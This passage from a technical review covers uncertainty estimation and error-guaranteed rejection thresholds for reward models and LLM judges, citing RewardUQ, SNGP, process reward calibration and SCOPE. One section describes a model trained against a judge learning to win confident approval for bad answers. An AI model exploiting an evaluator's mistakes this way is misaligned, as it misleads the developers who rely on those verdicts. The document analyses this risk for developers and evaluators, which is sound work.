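One reply is to fix the constant during training. *Helping or Herding?* adds a small penalty on the sum of the two rewards in each pair:

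$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-))^2\bigr].$$

In the example, every head would then score A at 0.5 and B at −0.5, so the spread would be zero. The penalty doesn't limit the margin, so in principle it doesn't reduce accuracy. *RewardUQ* calls this step crucial, but in its search for the best settings, the head ensemble did best without the penalty on three of ten base models. All three used the penalty for moving away from the random starting point, which may have kept the constants from drifting apart.

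Xu and colleagues prefer to model pairs directly. A pairwise model outputs the difference in reward between two answers, so there is no constant to fix, and learning from preferences becomes an ordinary classification problem. However, comparing every pair of 16 answers in both orders takes 240 passes, while a pointwise model can score all 16 answers in 16 passes.

For pairwise verdicts, an easier solution is to measure the spread of the margins rather than of the rewards. For an ensemble, this is the standard deviation of $r_k(x,y) - r_k(x,y')$ over the heads, and for a Bayesian head it is $\sqrt{(z-z')^{\top}H^{-1}(z-z')}$. The constant cancels in both, so the objection holds for intervals around single rewards but doesn't rule out using pointwise models to estimate uncertainty about which answer is better. Comparing two separate intervals is also more conservative than using the spread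 of margins, because it allows for the worst case in which one reward is too high and the other too low.

### The SNGP preference model

Xu and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of their pairwise model with a spectral-normalised Gaussian process, or SNGP. It needs one model and one pass per pair. Spectral normalisation limits how far the network's layers can stretch the distances between inputs, so that the distance between two hidden states remains a rough guide to how different the inputs are. The last hidden state $h$ then passes through a fixed random layer and a trained weighted sum:

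$$\phi(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2\sigma_k^2}{D}}\,\cos(Wh + b), \qquad g = \phi(h)^{\top}v.$$

$W$ and $b$ are random and never change, $D$ is the number of random features, $\sigma_k$ sets their scale, and $v$ holds the trained weights. After training, one more pass over the data computes a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and from it the uncertainty $u$ and the final margin $m$:

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^{\top}, \qquad u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi(h)^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi(h)}, \qquad m = \frac{g}{u}.$$

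Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability for training pair $i$, and $\tau$ and $\lambda$ are constants. The calculation closely resembles that of the Bayesian linear head, but it uses features of the whole pair instead of the difference between two embeddings. The value of $u$ is near 1 for pairs like those in the training data and rises with distance from them. If $g = 2$, the confidence is 0.88 at $u = 1$ and 0.80 at $u = 1.45$. The verdict never changes, because dividing $g$ by $u$ can't change its sign.

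Xu and colleagues treat $g$ as the aleatoric part and $u$ as the epistemic part, and use only $u$ to choose which pairs to send to a stronger judge. They reason that a stronger judge can make up for missing training data but not for real disagreement between people. This makes sense for routing but less for rejection, because a familiar pair of equally good answers has $g$ near 0 and $u$ near 1, so a filter on $u$ would accept a verdict that is close to a coin toss. The size of the final margin reflects both kinds of uncertainty, so it is probably the better score for rejection.

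The model was trained from Llama-3.1-8B on 6,766 preference pairs. Adding SNGP lowered its accuracy slightly, from 87.7% to 87.3% on RewardBench and from 68.7% to 68.0% on RM-Bench. On both benchmarks, accuracy fell as $u$ rose, and routing by $u$ worked better than routing at random. But the size of $u$ barely reflected how hard a benchmark was. It exceeded 1.30 for 42.5% of pairs in RewardBench and 44.1% in RM-Bench, although the error rate was about 13% on the first and 32% on the second. A threshold on $u$ that keeps errors low on one benchmark could therefore let through many errors on the other.

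### RewardUQ's comparison

*RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the reward intervals of the two answers don't overlap, which happens when $|r - r'| > \beta(u+u')$. A prediction is true if the preferred answer has the higher reward, and false otherwise. This gives four rates, each a share of all predictions: confident true (CT), unconfident true (UT), confident false (CF) and unconfident false (UF).

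These rates translate directly into the terms used for judges. If the user accepts only confident predictions, then

$$\text{coverage} = CT + CF, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{CF}{CT+CF},$$

and CF on its own is the generalised risk. To rank methods, *RewardUQ* combines the rates into one score. With $a = CT + UT$ for the overall accuracy,

$$RS_\alpha = \frac{CT}{a + \alpha(1-a)} - \frac{CF}{(1-a) + \alpha a}.$$

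At $\alpha = 0$, the score is the share of true predictions that are confident minus the share of false predictions that are confident, regardless of accuracy. At $\alpha = 1$, it is CT − CF. The experiments used $\alpha = 0.2$.

The table shows the score applied to 110 predictions, 100 of which are true. The counts for models A and B come from examples in *RewardUQ*. Model C has intervals of zero width, so it is always confident.

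| Model | CT | UT | CF | UF | Coverage | Selective risk | $RS_0$ | $RS_{0.2}$ | $RS_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 2 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.048 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| B | 70 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 0.68 | 0.067 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.091 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

For model A, $RS_{0.2}$ is 40/(100 + 2) − 2/(10 + 20) = 0.33. Model C gives no information about uncertainty but still gets the best score at $\alpha = 0.2$. Making a true prediction unconfident lowers the score by 1/102, while making a false one unconfident raises it by 1/30, so rejecting a group of predictions raises the score only if more than 23% of them are false. Only 12% of the predictions that A rejects are false, and 14% of those that B rejects. In the terms of Chow's rule, the score penalizes a rejection 0.23 times as much as an error. That penalty depends on the model's own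 accuracy and would be 0.37 for a model that is right 70% of the time, so the penalty can differ between two models in the same ranking.

The score also describes only one point on the risk-coverage curve, because $\beta$ is fixed. *RewardUQ* set $\beta$ to 2 for the head ensemble and dropout, and to 0.5 for the Bayesian head. Varying $\beta$ would trace the whole curve for each method and remove the effect of these choices.

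The four methods were trained on preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested on RewardBench. The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the head ensemble scored higher after training on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset.

The starting model mattered more. Methods did better when they started from Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which were already tuned on about 26 million preference pairs, than from the general-purpose Qwen3 models. The Bayesian head and the head ensemble gained most, because they never change the embedding they are given. When started from Qwen3, both did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a similar result, in which a new head on ordinary Qwen3.8-27B embeddings performed much worse than the paper's own trained decision model on JudgeBench and RM-Bench. In *RewardUQ*, the tuned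 start also raised accuracy, so better uncertainty estimates explain only part of the benefit.

The ranking score improved by less and less as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. The confident-false rate fell more slowly than the confident-true rate rose, but this is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems, because a rate that is already small has less room to fall. The calibration plots also show that the smaller models were slightly overconfident when their predictions departed from 0.5.

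*RewardUQ* did not test uncertainty estimates in reinforcement learning, where developers hope to use them to limit over-optimisation. It left this out deliberately, to assess the quality of the estimates separately from the quirks of training. This leaves a gap, because training pushes a model towards answers that the reward model overrates, and a fixed benchmark may contain few of them.

### Calibrating process reward models

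A process reward model already outputs a probability for each step, and most recent work tests its accuracy against the chance that the solver, the model writing the solution, will reach the right final answer from that step. That chance differs from the probability that the step is correct, and it depends on the solver. The same correct step might lead to the right answer 90% of the time with a strong solver and 20% with a weak one, so a reward model that reads only the text can't be calibrated for both.

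Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, measured this for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with six solvers. They estimated the true success rate $\tilde p$ by continuing each partial solution several times, and found that the rewards were usually too high. To correct them, they replaced the model's output layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the success rate, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. For quantile level $b$ and prediction $q$, the training loss is

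$$b\,\max(0,\,\tilde p - q) + (1-b)\,\max(0,\,q - \tilde p).$$

At $b = 0.1$, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size, so the prediction becomes a conservative lower estimate. The table shows the calibration error of the original reward and of the predicted median for three solvers. The training questions came from the same source as MATH500, while AIME is a harder competition.

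| Solver | MATH500: before | MATH500: after | AIME: before | AIME: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

The near-perfect result for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME is not very convincing, because the model solves only 0.4% of the problems and predicting zero every time would do about as well. The improvement for R1-Qwen-7B, which solves 14%, is more convincing. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression worked less well, especially on AIME, because they apply the same correction to a given score regardless of the question.

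A model that predicts quantiles separately can put the 90% quantile below the 80% one. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) prevents this with conditional optimal transport, which learns a single increasing function from quantile level to success rate for each hidden state. On average, this method reduced calibration error by 69.5% on MATH500 and 51.6% on AIME, compared with 47.1% and 25.2% for the paper's version of quantile regression.

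That lead is uncertain. The MATH500 figures include questions used for training. On AIME with R1-Qwen-7B, Ma and colleagues report errors of 0.42 for their method and 0.43 for quantile regression, while Park and colleagues got 0.069 with quantile regression. The test conditions evidently differed, since the uncorrected rewards also had larger errors in the later paper (0.77 against 0.51), but its quantile regression baseline may have been weak. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fix a reward model that ranks steps poorly. With another reward model, ReasonEval-7B, their method worsened the Brier score for Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500 from 0.143 to 0.216.

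BetaPRM, from Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, separates closeness from ignorance for single steps. It predicts a mean success rate $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, which together define a beta distribution over the true rate with standard deviation

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

A reward of 0.8 has a standard deviation of 0.18 if $\kappa = 4$ and 0.04 if $\kappa = 99$. Training maximises the probability of the observed count, such as 12 successes in 16 continuations, instead of treating 0.75 as exact. This is sensible because a rate estimated from 16 trials has a standard error of about 0.11. When the model chose the best of 16 solutions to problems with images, with a penalty for uncertain steps, average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with a standard process reward model. The F1 score for detecting faulty steps changed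 by only −0.6 to +1.2 points, so the benefit seems to come from discounting uncertain rewards rather than from judging steps more accurately.

In tests by Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, BetaPRM was worse calibrated than a standard model, with an average error of 0.286 against 0.257. They split the error of a reward $r$ into two parts. If $q_1$ is the success rate of the solver that produced the training labels and $q_2$ that of the solver in use, then

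$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2).$$

The first part comes from imperfect training and the second from the change of solver. Their method, BayesianPRM, trains an ensemble of reward heads and a small network that predicts which heads are reliable for a given step. It then multiplies each head's weight by $e^{-r_k/\beta_2}$, where $r_k$ is the head's reward and $\beta_2$ is a constant, to favour low rewards. Two equally reliable heads with rewards of 0.9 and 0.5 would average 0.70, but with $\beta_2 = 0.4$ the weighting lowers this to 0.61. The average calibration error fell to 0.186. Lowering the rewards helps when the solver in use is weaker than the one that produced the labels, as is common, but it would worsen calibration for a stronger solver.

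In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the decision model predicts whether each step is correct, which is closer to the verdicts that a user would accept or reject. On ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions with labelled errors, 100 labels were enough to reduce the calibration error from 0.073 to 0.011. A correction fitted on one domain also worked on others, except code. The step probabilities separated correct steps from faulty ones with an AUROC of 0.972, but this does not measure how well they separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

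## Setting a rejection threshold with an error guarantee

The user has to choose a threshold for any uncertainty score. The simplest method is to treat the score as the probability that the verdict is correct, so a user who wants to keep errors below 10% accepts verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.90. Jung and colleagues tried this with GPT-4-turbo as the judge. They randomly split each dataset 1,000 times into a calibration set, whose labels the user may consult, and a test set. On TL;DR, the collection of summaries, thresholds chosen this way met the target of 90% agreement with people in 42% of runs. On Chatbot Arena, they met the 85% target in 0.1% of runs, because the judge was overconfident.

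Tuning the threshold on the calibration set avoids relying on the judge's own scale. Jung and colleagues took the loosest threshold with a calibration error rate within the target, and it met the target in 47.5% of runs on TL;DR and 54.4% on Chatbot Arena. Results near 50% are to be expected, because the calibration error rate is only an estimate. When it is just under a 10% target, the true rate is roughly as likely to be higher as lower. Searching for the loosest threshold makes the true rate more likely to exceed the target, since the search tends to select thresholds where the calibration set happened to contain few errors.

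The ten verdicts from the earlier example show that such a threshold gives little assurance about the true error rate. With a target error rate of 30%, tuning accepts all ten because only three are wrong. Yet a judge that is wrong half the time would make three or fewer errors in 17% of samples of ten.

An error guarantee needs a safety margin, whose size depends on what is guaranteed. Jung and colleagues limit the chance that the calibration set leads to a threshold with too high an error rate. Badshah and colleagues, in *SCOPE*, try to limit the average error rate across all the calibration sets the user might have drawn.

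### Limiting the chance of a bad threshold

Jung and colleagues want a threshold whose true selective risk is at most $\alpha$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set. They start from the exact binomial bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Suppose a threshold accepts $m$ calibration verdicts and $w$ of them are wrong. If the verdicts are independent, $w$ follows a binomial distribution with an unknown error rate $R$. The upper bound is the largest error rate at which $w$ or fewer errors would still have a probability of at least $\delta$:

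$$R^{+} = \sup\{R : P(\text{Bin}(m,R)\le w)\ge\delta\}.$$

Statistical software computes the bound as the $1-\delta$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $w+1$ and $m-w$. For three errors in ten verdicts and $\delta = 0.1$, it is 0.55.

Certifying a risk of at most 10% with 90% confidence takes 22 accepted verdicts if none are wrong, because the number of accepted verdicts $m$ must satisfy $0.9^m \le 0.1$. If five are wrong, it takes 91, which is an observed error rate of 5.5%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound, the observed error rate plus $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2m)}$, but it requires 116 verdicts even with no errors.

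Steps from the same maths solution are not independent, so the bound is too optimistic for them.

The bound is valid for one threshold that the user fixed in advance. Someone who tries 100 thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes gives luck 100 chances. The Bonferroni correction compensates by testing each threshold at $\delta/100$, which raises the requirement from 22 error-free verdicts to 66. Fixed-sequence testing avoids that cost:

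1. Before looking at the calibration labels, list the candidate thresholds from strictest to loosest.
2. Compute the upper bound at the strictest threshold. If it exceeds $\alpha$, certify nothing.
3. Otherwise move to the next threshold, and stop at the first one whose bound exceeds $\alpha$.
4. Use the last threshold that passed.

To see why this needs no correction, let $\lambda^*$ be the first threshold on the list whose true risk exceeds $\alpha$. The procedure can only end at a threshold with true risk above $\alpha$ if it accepts $\lambda^*$. It does so only if the bound at $\lambda^*$ is too low, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. Mistakes further down the list don't increase this probability, because the procedure gets there only after accepting $\lambda^*$.

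Jung and colleagues justify the method by noting that risk tends to rise as the threshold loosens. The error guarantee doesn't depend on this, but a temporary rise in risk makes the procedure stop early, which lowers coverage. Their proof applies the bound for a fixed threshold directly to the chosen threshold, skipping the reasoning about $\lambda^*$, but the conclusion is correct if the list of thresholds is fixed in advance.

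The strictest threshold has to accept at least 22 verdicts, or the procedure will stop at once even if the judge is perfect. Users can find a suitable starting threshold from unlabelled verdicts.

Related methods for filtering a model's own answers search for the threshold in different ways. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *COIN*, stop at the first threshold that fails and note that this makes a Bonferroni correction unnecessary. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, keep searching after a failure and take the loosest threshold that passes. In their proof, they correctly account for the repeated tests by testing $K$ preset thresholds at $\delta/K$ each. But their printed algorithm tests every observed score at the uncorrected $\delta$, so a developer who copies it doesn't get the theorem's guarantee.

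Jung and colleagues set $\delta = 0.1$ and used about 400 to 500 calibration labels. The table gives the coverage of each method, followed by the share of runs that met the target. Auto-J is a benchmark for testing judges.

| Dataset and target agreement | Hand-picked | Tuned | Fixed-sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 90% | 89.6% / 42.0% | 57.7% / 47.5% | 55.7% / 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, 85% | 95.2% / 0.1% | 60.9% / 54.4% | 63.2% / 91.0% |
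| Auto-J, 80% | 72.0% / 2.4% | 42.9% / 56.5% | 42.6% / 90.2% |

Fixed-sequence testing met the target in slightly over 90% of runs on all three datasets, as guaranteed. It seems to reduce coverage very little, but the results aren't directly comparable because the hand-picked and tuned thresholds applied to GPT-4-turbo alone, while the fixed-sequence results come from a cascade that also used Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo. These judges all date from 2024 or earlier. Better judges should raise coverage, but the guarantee doesn't depend on which judge is used.

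### Limiting the average error rate

SCOPE uses a smaller margin. Let $S_i(t)$ be 1 if threshold $t$ accepts calibration verdict $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $W_i$ be 1 if the verdict is wrong. Badshah and colleagues take the loosest threshold that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i(t)\,(W_i-\alpha)\le -1.$$

Each right verdict that the threshold accepts adds $-\alpha$ to the sum, and each wrong one adds $1-\alpha$. With $k$ errors among $m$ accepted verdicts, the sum is $k(1-\alpha)-(m-k)\alpha = k-\alpha m$. The condition is therefore

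$$m \ge \frac{k+1}{\alpha}.$$

Plain tuning requires only $m \ge k/\alpha$, so SCOPE behaves as if the calibration set contained one more error than it does. The extra error stands for the next verdict, which may turn out to be wrong. For a target risk of 10%, the methods need this many accepted verdicts:

| Errors among accepted verdicts | Plain tuning | SCOPE | Clopper-Pearson, 90% confidence |
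|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 22 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 38 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 52 |
| 5 | 50 | 60 | 91 |

The SCOPE margin soon becomes very small. With 500 accepted verdicts, plain tuning allows 50 errors, SCOPE allows 49, and the Clopper-Pearson bound allows about 40.

The experiments used 1,000 random splits of each benchmark's 2,000 pairs, with half for calibration and half for testing. The uncertainty score was bidirectional preference entropy, which uses both orders of the answers. The table shows coverage and selective risk for a 10% target.

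| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% / 0.097 | 59.4% / 0.099 | 43.0% / 0.099 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% / 0.098 | 89.2% / 0.099 | 46.6% / 0.097 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% / 0.099 | 98.3% / 0.098 | 55.1% / 0.099 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% / 0.098 | 93.5% / 0.099 | 58.3% / 0.099 |

Average risk was just below the target in every case. Coverage varied far more and fell steeply for stricter targets. At a 5% target on MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B kept 1.8% of its verdicts and Llama-3.1-70B kept 7.2%. At a 10% target on JudgeBench, where the wrong answers are subtle, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge kept 2.3% and the 14-billion-parameter one kept 11.4%.

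A few hundred labels are enough to reach most of this coverage. On MT-Bench, the threshold kept 36.0% of Llama-3.1-70B's verdicts when calibrated on 50 labels, 49.9% with 200 and 54.8% with 1,000.

Badshah and colleagues also report that SCOPE accepted more verdicts than plain tuning in ten of twelve cases, while tuning slightly exceeded the 10% target in all twelve. The extra accepted verdicts must come from judging in both orders, since the tuned baseline used token probability from a single call. SCOPE's threshold rule is stricter, so with the same scores and verdicts it could only accept the same number or fewer.

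A comparison with Jung and colleagues' method on MT-Bench has a similar problem. Their method kept 17% to 23% of verdicts, while SCOPE kept 25% to 54%. But their method used a confidence score with only three possible values, so its threshold could accept hardly anything except unanimous votes. It also gave a stronger guarantee, and the result doesn't show how much each difference reduced coverage.

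### A gap in the proof

The sum in SCOPE's condition can fall, rise and fall again as the threshold loosens, which creates a serious problem for the proof. For the ten verdicts and a 30% target, the condition holds with four verdicts accepted, fails with five or six, holds again with seven, and fails from eight onwards, so SCOPE accepts seven. Fixed-sequence testing at 90% confidence would not certify any threshold, since even an error-free run would have to be seven verdicts long.

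SCOPE builds on conformal risk control, which requires the calibration verdicts and the new verdict to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The usual proof starts with a threshold computed from all $n+1$ verdicts. Each verdict plays the same role in that threshold, so the new one has no higher expected loss than the others. The actual threshold uses only the $n$ calibration verdicts, so the proof also requires that the loss change in only one direction as the threshold increases.

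SCOPE's loss doesn't do that. The published proof instead treats all $n+1$ verdicts alike at a threshold computed from only $n$ of them. Those $n$ verdicts differ from the remaining one because the procedure chose the threshold to make their losses small. The proof in *LEC* (2025), from which SCOPE takes its condition, relies on the same symmetry.

A simple case shows that the theorem is false as stated. Suppose every verdict has an 11% chance of being wrong, whatever its uncertainty score. Any threshold that accepts anything then has a selective risk of 11%, above the 10% target, so SCOPE should reject everything. But it certifies a threshold whenever the ten most confident calibration verdicts are all right, which has a probability of 31%. If the error rate is instead 30% for every verdict, that probability falls to 2.8%, but the accepted verdicts are then wrong 30% of the time.

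*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) confirms that the original method can "fail arbitrarily badly" when the loss is not monotonic. It proves guarantees that depend on stability, which is how much the risk changes after adding or removing one calibration point. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows that with a fixed list of $m$ thresholds and $n$ calibration points, the loss can exceed its target by an amount of order $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$. For 100 thresholds and 1,000 calibration points, that expression is 0.068 before any constants, which is a worst case but large compared with a 10% target.

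SCOPE's measured risks stayed near 10% because its scores were informative and its calibration sets were large. These results are good evidence that the method works under those conditions, but not with a small calibration set or a weak score. A low average risk can also be misleading when coverage is very low, because the theorem concerns total errors divided by total acceptances, whereas the experiments average the risk over splits. If splits that accept nothing count as zero risk, they lower the average, which could explain why Qwen2.5-7B had an average risk of only 0.052 on JudgeBench.

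### What a user with one calibration set gets

An error guarantee that holds on average can still fail for a particular user's threshold. When Badshah and colleagues applied SCOPE to Skywork-Critic on MT-Bench, the risk had a mean of 0.098 and a standard deviation of 0.023 across splits. If the distribution was roughly normal, about 46% of the splits exceeded the 10% target and one in six exceeded 12%. Some of this spread comes from the limited size of the test sets, but a user who calibrates once should still expect a nearly 50% chance of missing the target, usually by a small amount.

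With Jung and colleagues' guarantee at $\delta = 0.1$, the chance of getting a threshold whose error rate exceeds the target is at most 10%. Users who get such a threshold won't know it, and the guarantee doesn't limit how far over the target they are. It is still better than average control for someone who sets one threshold and applies it to a million verdicts. Average control suits an organisation that calibrates many thresholds on separate datasets and cares about its total error rate, since the high and low error rates balance out.

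Both guarantees concern the long-run error rate, so the error rate in a single batch can be higher. With a true risk of 10%, a batch of 50 accepted verdicts contains more than five errors 38% of the time. The guarantees also don't limit the error rate within each subgroup. If 80% of the accepted verdicts concern casual chat and are wrong 5% of the time, the other 20% could concern code and be wrong 30% of the time, and the overall risk would still be 10%.

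### Searching for two thresholds

Some systems have more than one threshold. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah et al.), a judge first checks a factual answer from its own knowledge, and the system accepts the verdict if its uncertainty is at most $t_1$. Otherwise the judge checks the answer again using web search results, and the system applies a second threshold $t_2$ to the new verdict. For any fixed pair $(t_1, t_2)$, the system either accepts or rejects the verdict on each calibration item, and the number of errors among the accepted verdicts follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper-Pearson bound therefore applies to the pair as it does to a single threshold.

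However, the method searches all combinations of observed scores and keeps the pair with the highest coverage among those that pass. The bound holds for a pair fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a pair selected this way. With 1,000 calibration items there can be a million pairs, and fixed-sequence testing can't be used because they have no natural order from strict to loose.

An appendix acknowledges this and gives a Bonferroni variant, which divides $\delta$ by the number of pairs. At 95% confidence and a 10% target error rate, correcting for a million pairs raises the number of error-free verdicts required from 29 to 160. The table compares the two versions' coverage on four sets of factual questions, with Qwen3-8B as the judge.

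| Dataset | Target risk | Uncorrected | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10% | 63% | 1% |
| TriviaQA | 15% | 91% | 64% |
| PopQA | 10% | 87% | 0% |
| PopQA | 15% | 100% | 93% |
| NQ-Open | 20% | 82% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | 20% | 74% | 30% |

The correction rejects few extra verdicts when the judge's error rate is well below the target, but too many for the judge to be useful when the error rate is close to it. Badshah and colleagues argue that the correction is far too cautious, because neighbouring pairs accept almost the same verdicts and so a million pairs don't provide a million separate chances of error. This is plausible, and average risk stayed within the target without the correction in all 32 combinations of answering model, judge and dataset.

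But those averages don't test the guarantee that at least 95% of calibration sets lead to a pair that meets the risk target. With a 20% target, the average risk was often 18%, with a standard deviation of 1 to 2 percentage points across splits. About 2% of splits would exceed the target if the standard deviation were 1 point, and about 16% would if it were 2 points.

A user could avoid both the gap and the million-fold correction by splitting the calibration labels into two parts. The first would be used to choose a short sequence of pairs, ordered from strict to loose, and the second to run fixed-sequence testing on that sequence. Jung and colleagues instead keep the correction small by calibrating their three judges in turn, each on the verdicts that the previous judges rejected, and allowing each a failure probability of $\delta/3$. This raises the requirement from 22 error-free verdicts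 to 33.

### When the inputs change

Every guarantee so far assumes that future verdicts come from the same source as the calibration set. Badshah and colleagues tested SCOPE without this assumption by calibrating it on one benchmark and applying the threshold to another. The table shows the resulting risk for a 10% target.

| Calibrated on | Applied to | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B | Llama 70B |
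|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | MT-Bench | 0.157 | 0.183 | 0.193 | 0.189 |
| RewardBench | Chatbot Arena | 0.149 | 0.187 | 0.203 | 0.171 |
| MT-Bench | RewardBench | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.035 | 0.053 |
| MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena | 0.079 | 0.091 | 0.090 | 0.099 |
| Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench | 0.122 | 0.103 | 0.107 | 0.099 |

Applying a threshold set on easy material to hard material nearly doubled the risk in most cases. Qwen2.5-32B is right so often on RewardBench that the threshold set there rejects almost nothing. On Chatbot Arena, the same threshold accepted 97.7% of verdicts and barely changed the error rate. Applying a threshold set on hard material to easy material kept the risk low but rejected more verdicts than necessary.

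Monitoring coverage would not have revealed the increase in errors. The RewardBench threshold accepted about 98% of Qwen2.5-32B's verdicts on all three benchmarks, while the judge's error rate ranged from 10% to 20%. Detecting the increase requires new labels, but a small sample is enough. If the true risk has risen to 20%, a random sample of 100 accepted verdicts will contain more than ten errors over 99% of the time.

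Milder changes did less damage. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from others. With an 85% target, the guarantee held in 91.0% of runs, though coverage fell from 63.2% in the ordinary experiment to 55.4%. The user questions were still of the same kind, and people labelled the answers in the same way.

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches on two datasets after about three months. The top three results had changed substantially, with an average overlap, ignoring order, of 0.47 on TriviaQA and 0.40 on HotpotQA. The old thresholds still kept average risk within the target, and coverage moved by no more than six percentage points. The new pages were apparently about as useful to the judge as the old ones.

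### When a model trains against the judge

Training a model on a judge's verdicts changes the judge's inputs in a particularly harmful way, because it rewards any answer the judge approves, including those it approves by mistake. If the developer uses only confident verdicts, the model learns to produce answers about which the judge is confident, and the threshold cannot catch the judge's confident mistakes.

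Suppose that, before training, the judge confidently approves 42 of every 100 answers and two of those are bad, an error rate of about 5%. After training, it confidently approves 50 good answers and 20 bad ones. The judge and the threshold haven't changed, but 20 of the 70 approvals are now wrong, or 29%. Coverage has also risen, which could easily be mistaken for progress.

These numbers are invented, and there is little evidence on this question. Badshah and colleagues warn that strategic behaviour by models may weaken SCOPE's guarantee, but their experiments use fixed sets of answers. Jung and colleagues' test with new chatbots doesn't settle the question either, because those chatbots had not been trained to get favourable verdicts from the judges in the experiment. A developer should therefore assume that a guarantee obtained before training no longer holds.

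Recalibrating on labelled answers from the current model restores the guarantee for that model, but each recalibration is another chance to get a bad threshold. If each of ten independent calibrations has a 90% chance of producing a good threshold, the chance that all ten do is only 35%. The developer can keep the overall chance at 90% by setting the failure probability of each calibration to 1%, though this lowers coverage somewhat.

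### Disputed, tied and wrong labels

A guarantee limits disagreement with the reference labels, so it depends on how those labels are defined. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues labelled the same factual answers by three methods and recalibrated for each. On NQ-Open with a 15% error target, Qwen3-14B kept 56% of its verdicts when another language model decided whether an answer matched the known one, but none when the labels came from exact matching or word overlap. Those two methods mark many correct answers as wrong, so the judge seemed to make more errors than it did.

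The more generous labels aren't necessarily safer, because the model that produced them, Qwen2.5-7B, comes from the same family as three of the four judges. It saw the known answer, but it may still share some of their mistakes. If the label and the judge are wrong together on 5% of the accepted verdicts, a measured risk of 10% is really 15%, and calibrating on those labels can't reveal the difference.

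Random mistakes in the labels have the opposite effect. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped and the true error rate is $r$, the error rate that the user observes is

$$r(1-\varepsilon)+(1-r)\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the observed rate stays at or below 10% only if $r$ is at most 0.056. Badshah and colleagues flipped 5% of SCOPE's calibration labels and found true risks between 0.046 and 0.056, as the formula predicts. Coverage for Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench fell from 54.8% to 14.7%. With 10% of labels flipped, even a perfect judge would appear to be wrong 10% of the time, and coverage ranged from 1% to 20% across all judges and benchmarks. Random noise therefore makes the method overcautious rather than unsafe, but a user with noisy labels may be unable to meet a strict target.

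Genuine disagreement between people has a similar effect when each pair has only one label. If nine people in ten prefer answer A, even a judge that always chooses A will disagree with one label in ten. When a pair has several labels, Jung and colleagues use the majority choice as the reference. This makes higher targets attainable, but the guarantee then covers only agreement with the majority, and the error rate no longer reflects the minority's view.

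Ties are harder to handle, and most of these experiments leave them out. Before testing SCOPE, Badshah and colleagues removed every pair that people had labelled a tie. This makes the results look better, because the answers in those pairs are the hardest to separate and because the judge must pick a winner, so either verdict would disagree with a tie label. Users can't remove ties in advance, because they don't know which pairs people would call tied.

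Suppose 200 of every 1,000 new pairs are ties. The judge accepts half of the other 800 and gets 40 of those 400 wrong, which meets a 10% target. If it also accepts a quarter of the ties, it adds 50 verdicts that all disagree with the label, and the risk rises to 90/450, or 20%.

On the Auto-J dataset, which keeps a tie label, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on only 63.2% of comparisons, compared with 77.8% on Chatbot Arena. Jung and colleagues suggest ties as a reason for the lower agreement, though the datasets also differ in other ways. Their guarantee still held in 90.2% of runs at an 80% target, because the calibration set also contained ties. Whether a tie should count as an error depends on the use. Choosing either of two equally good answers for a customer does no harm, but recording a win for one of them makes a leaderboard inaccurate.

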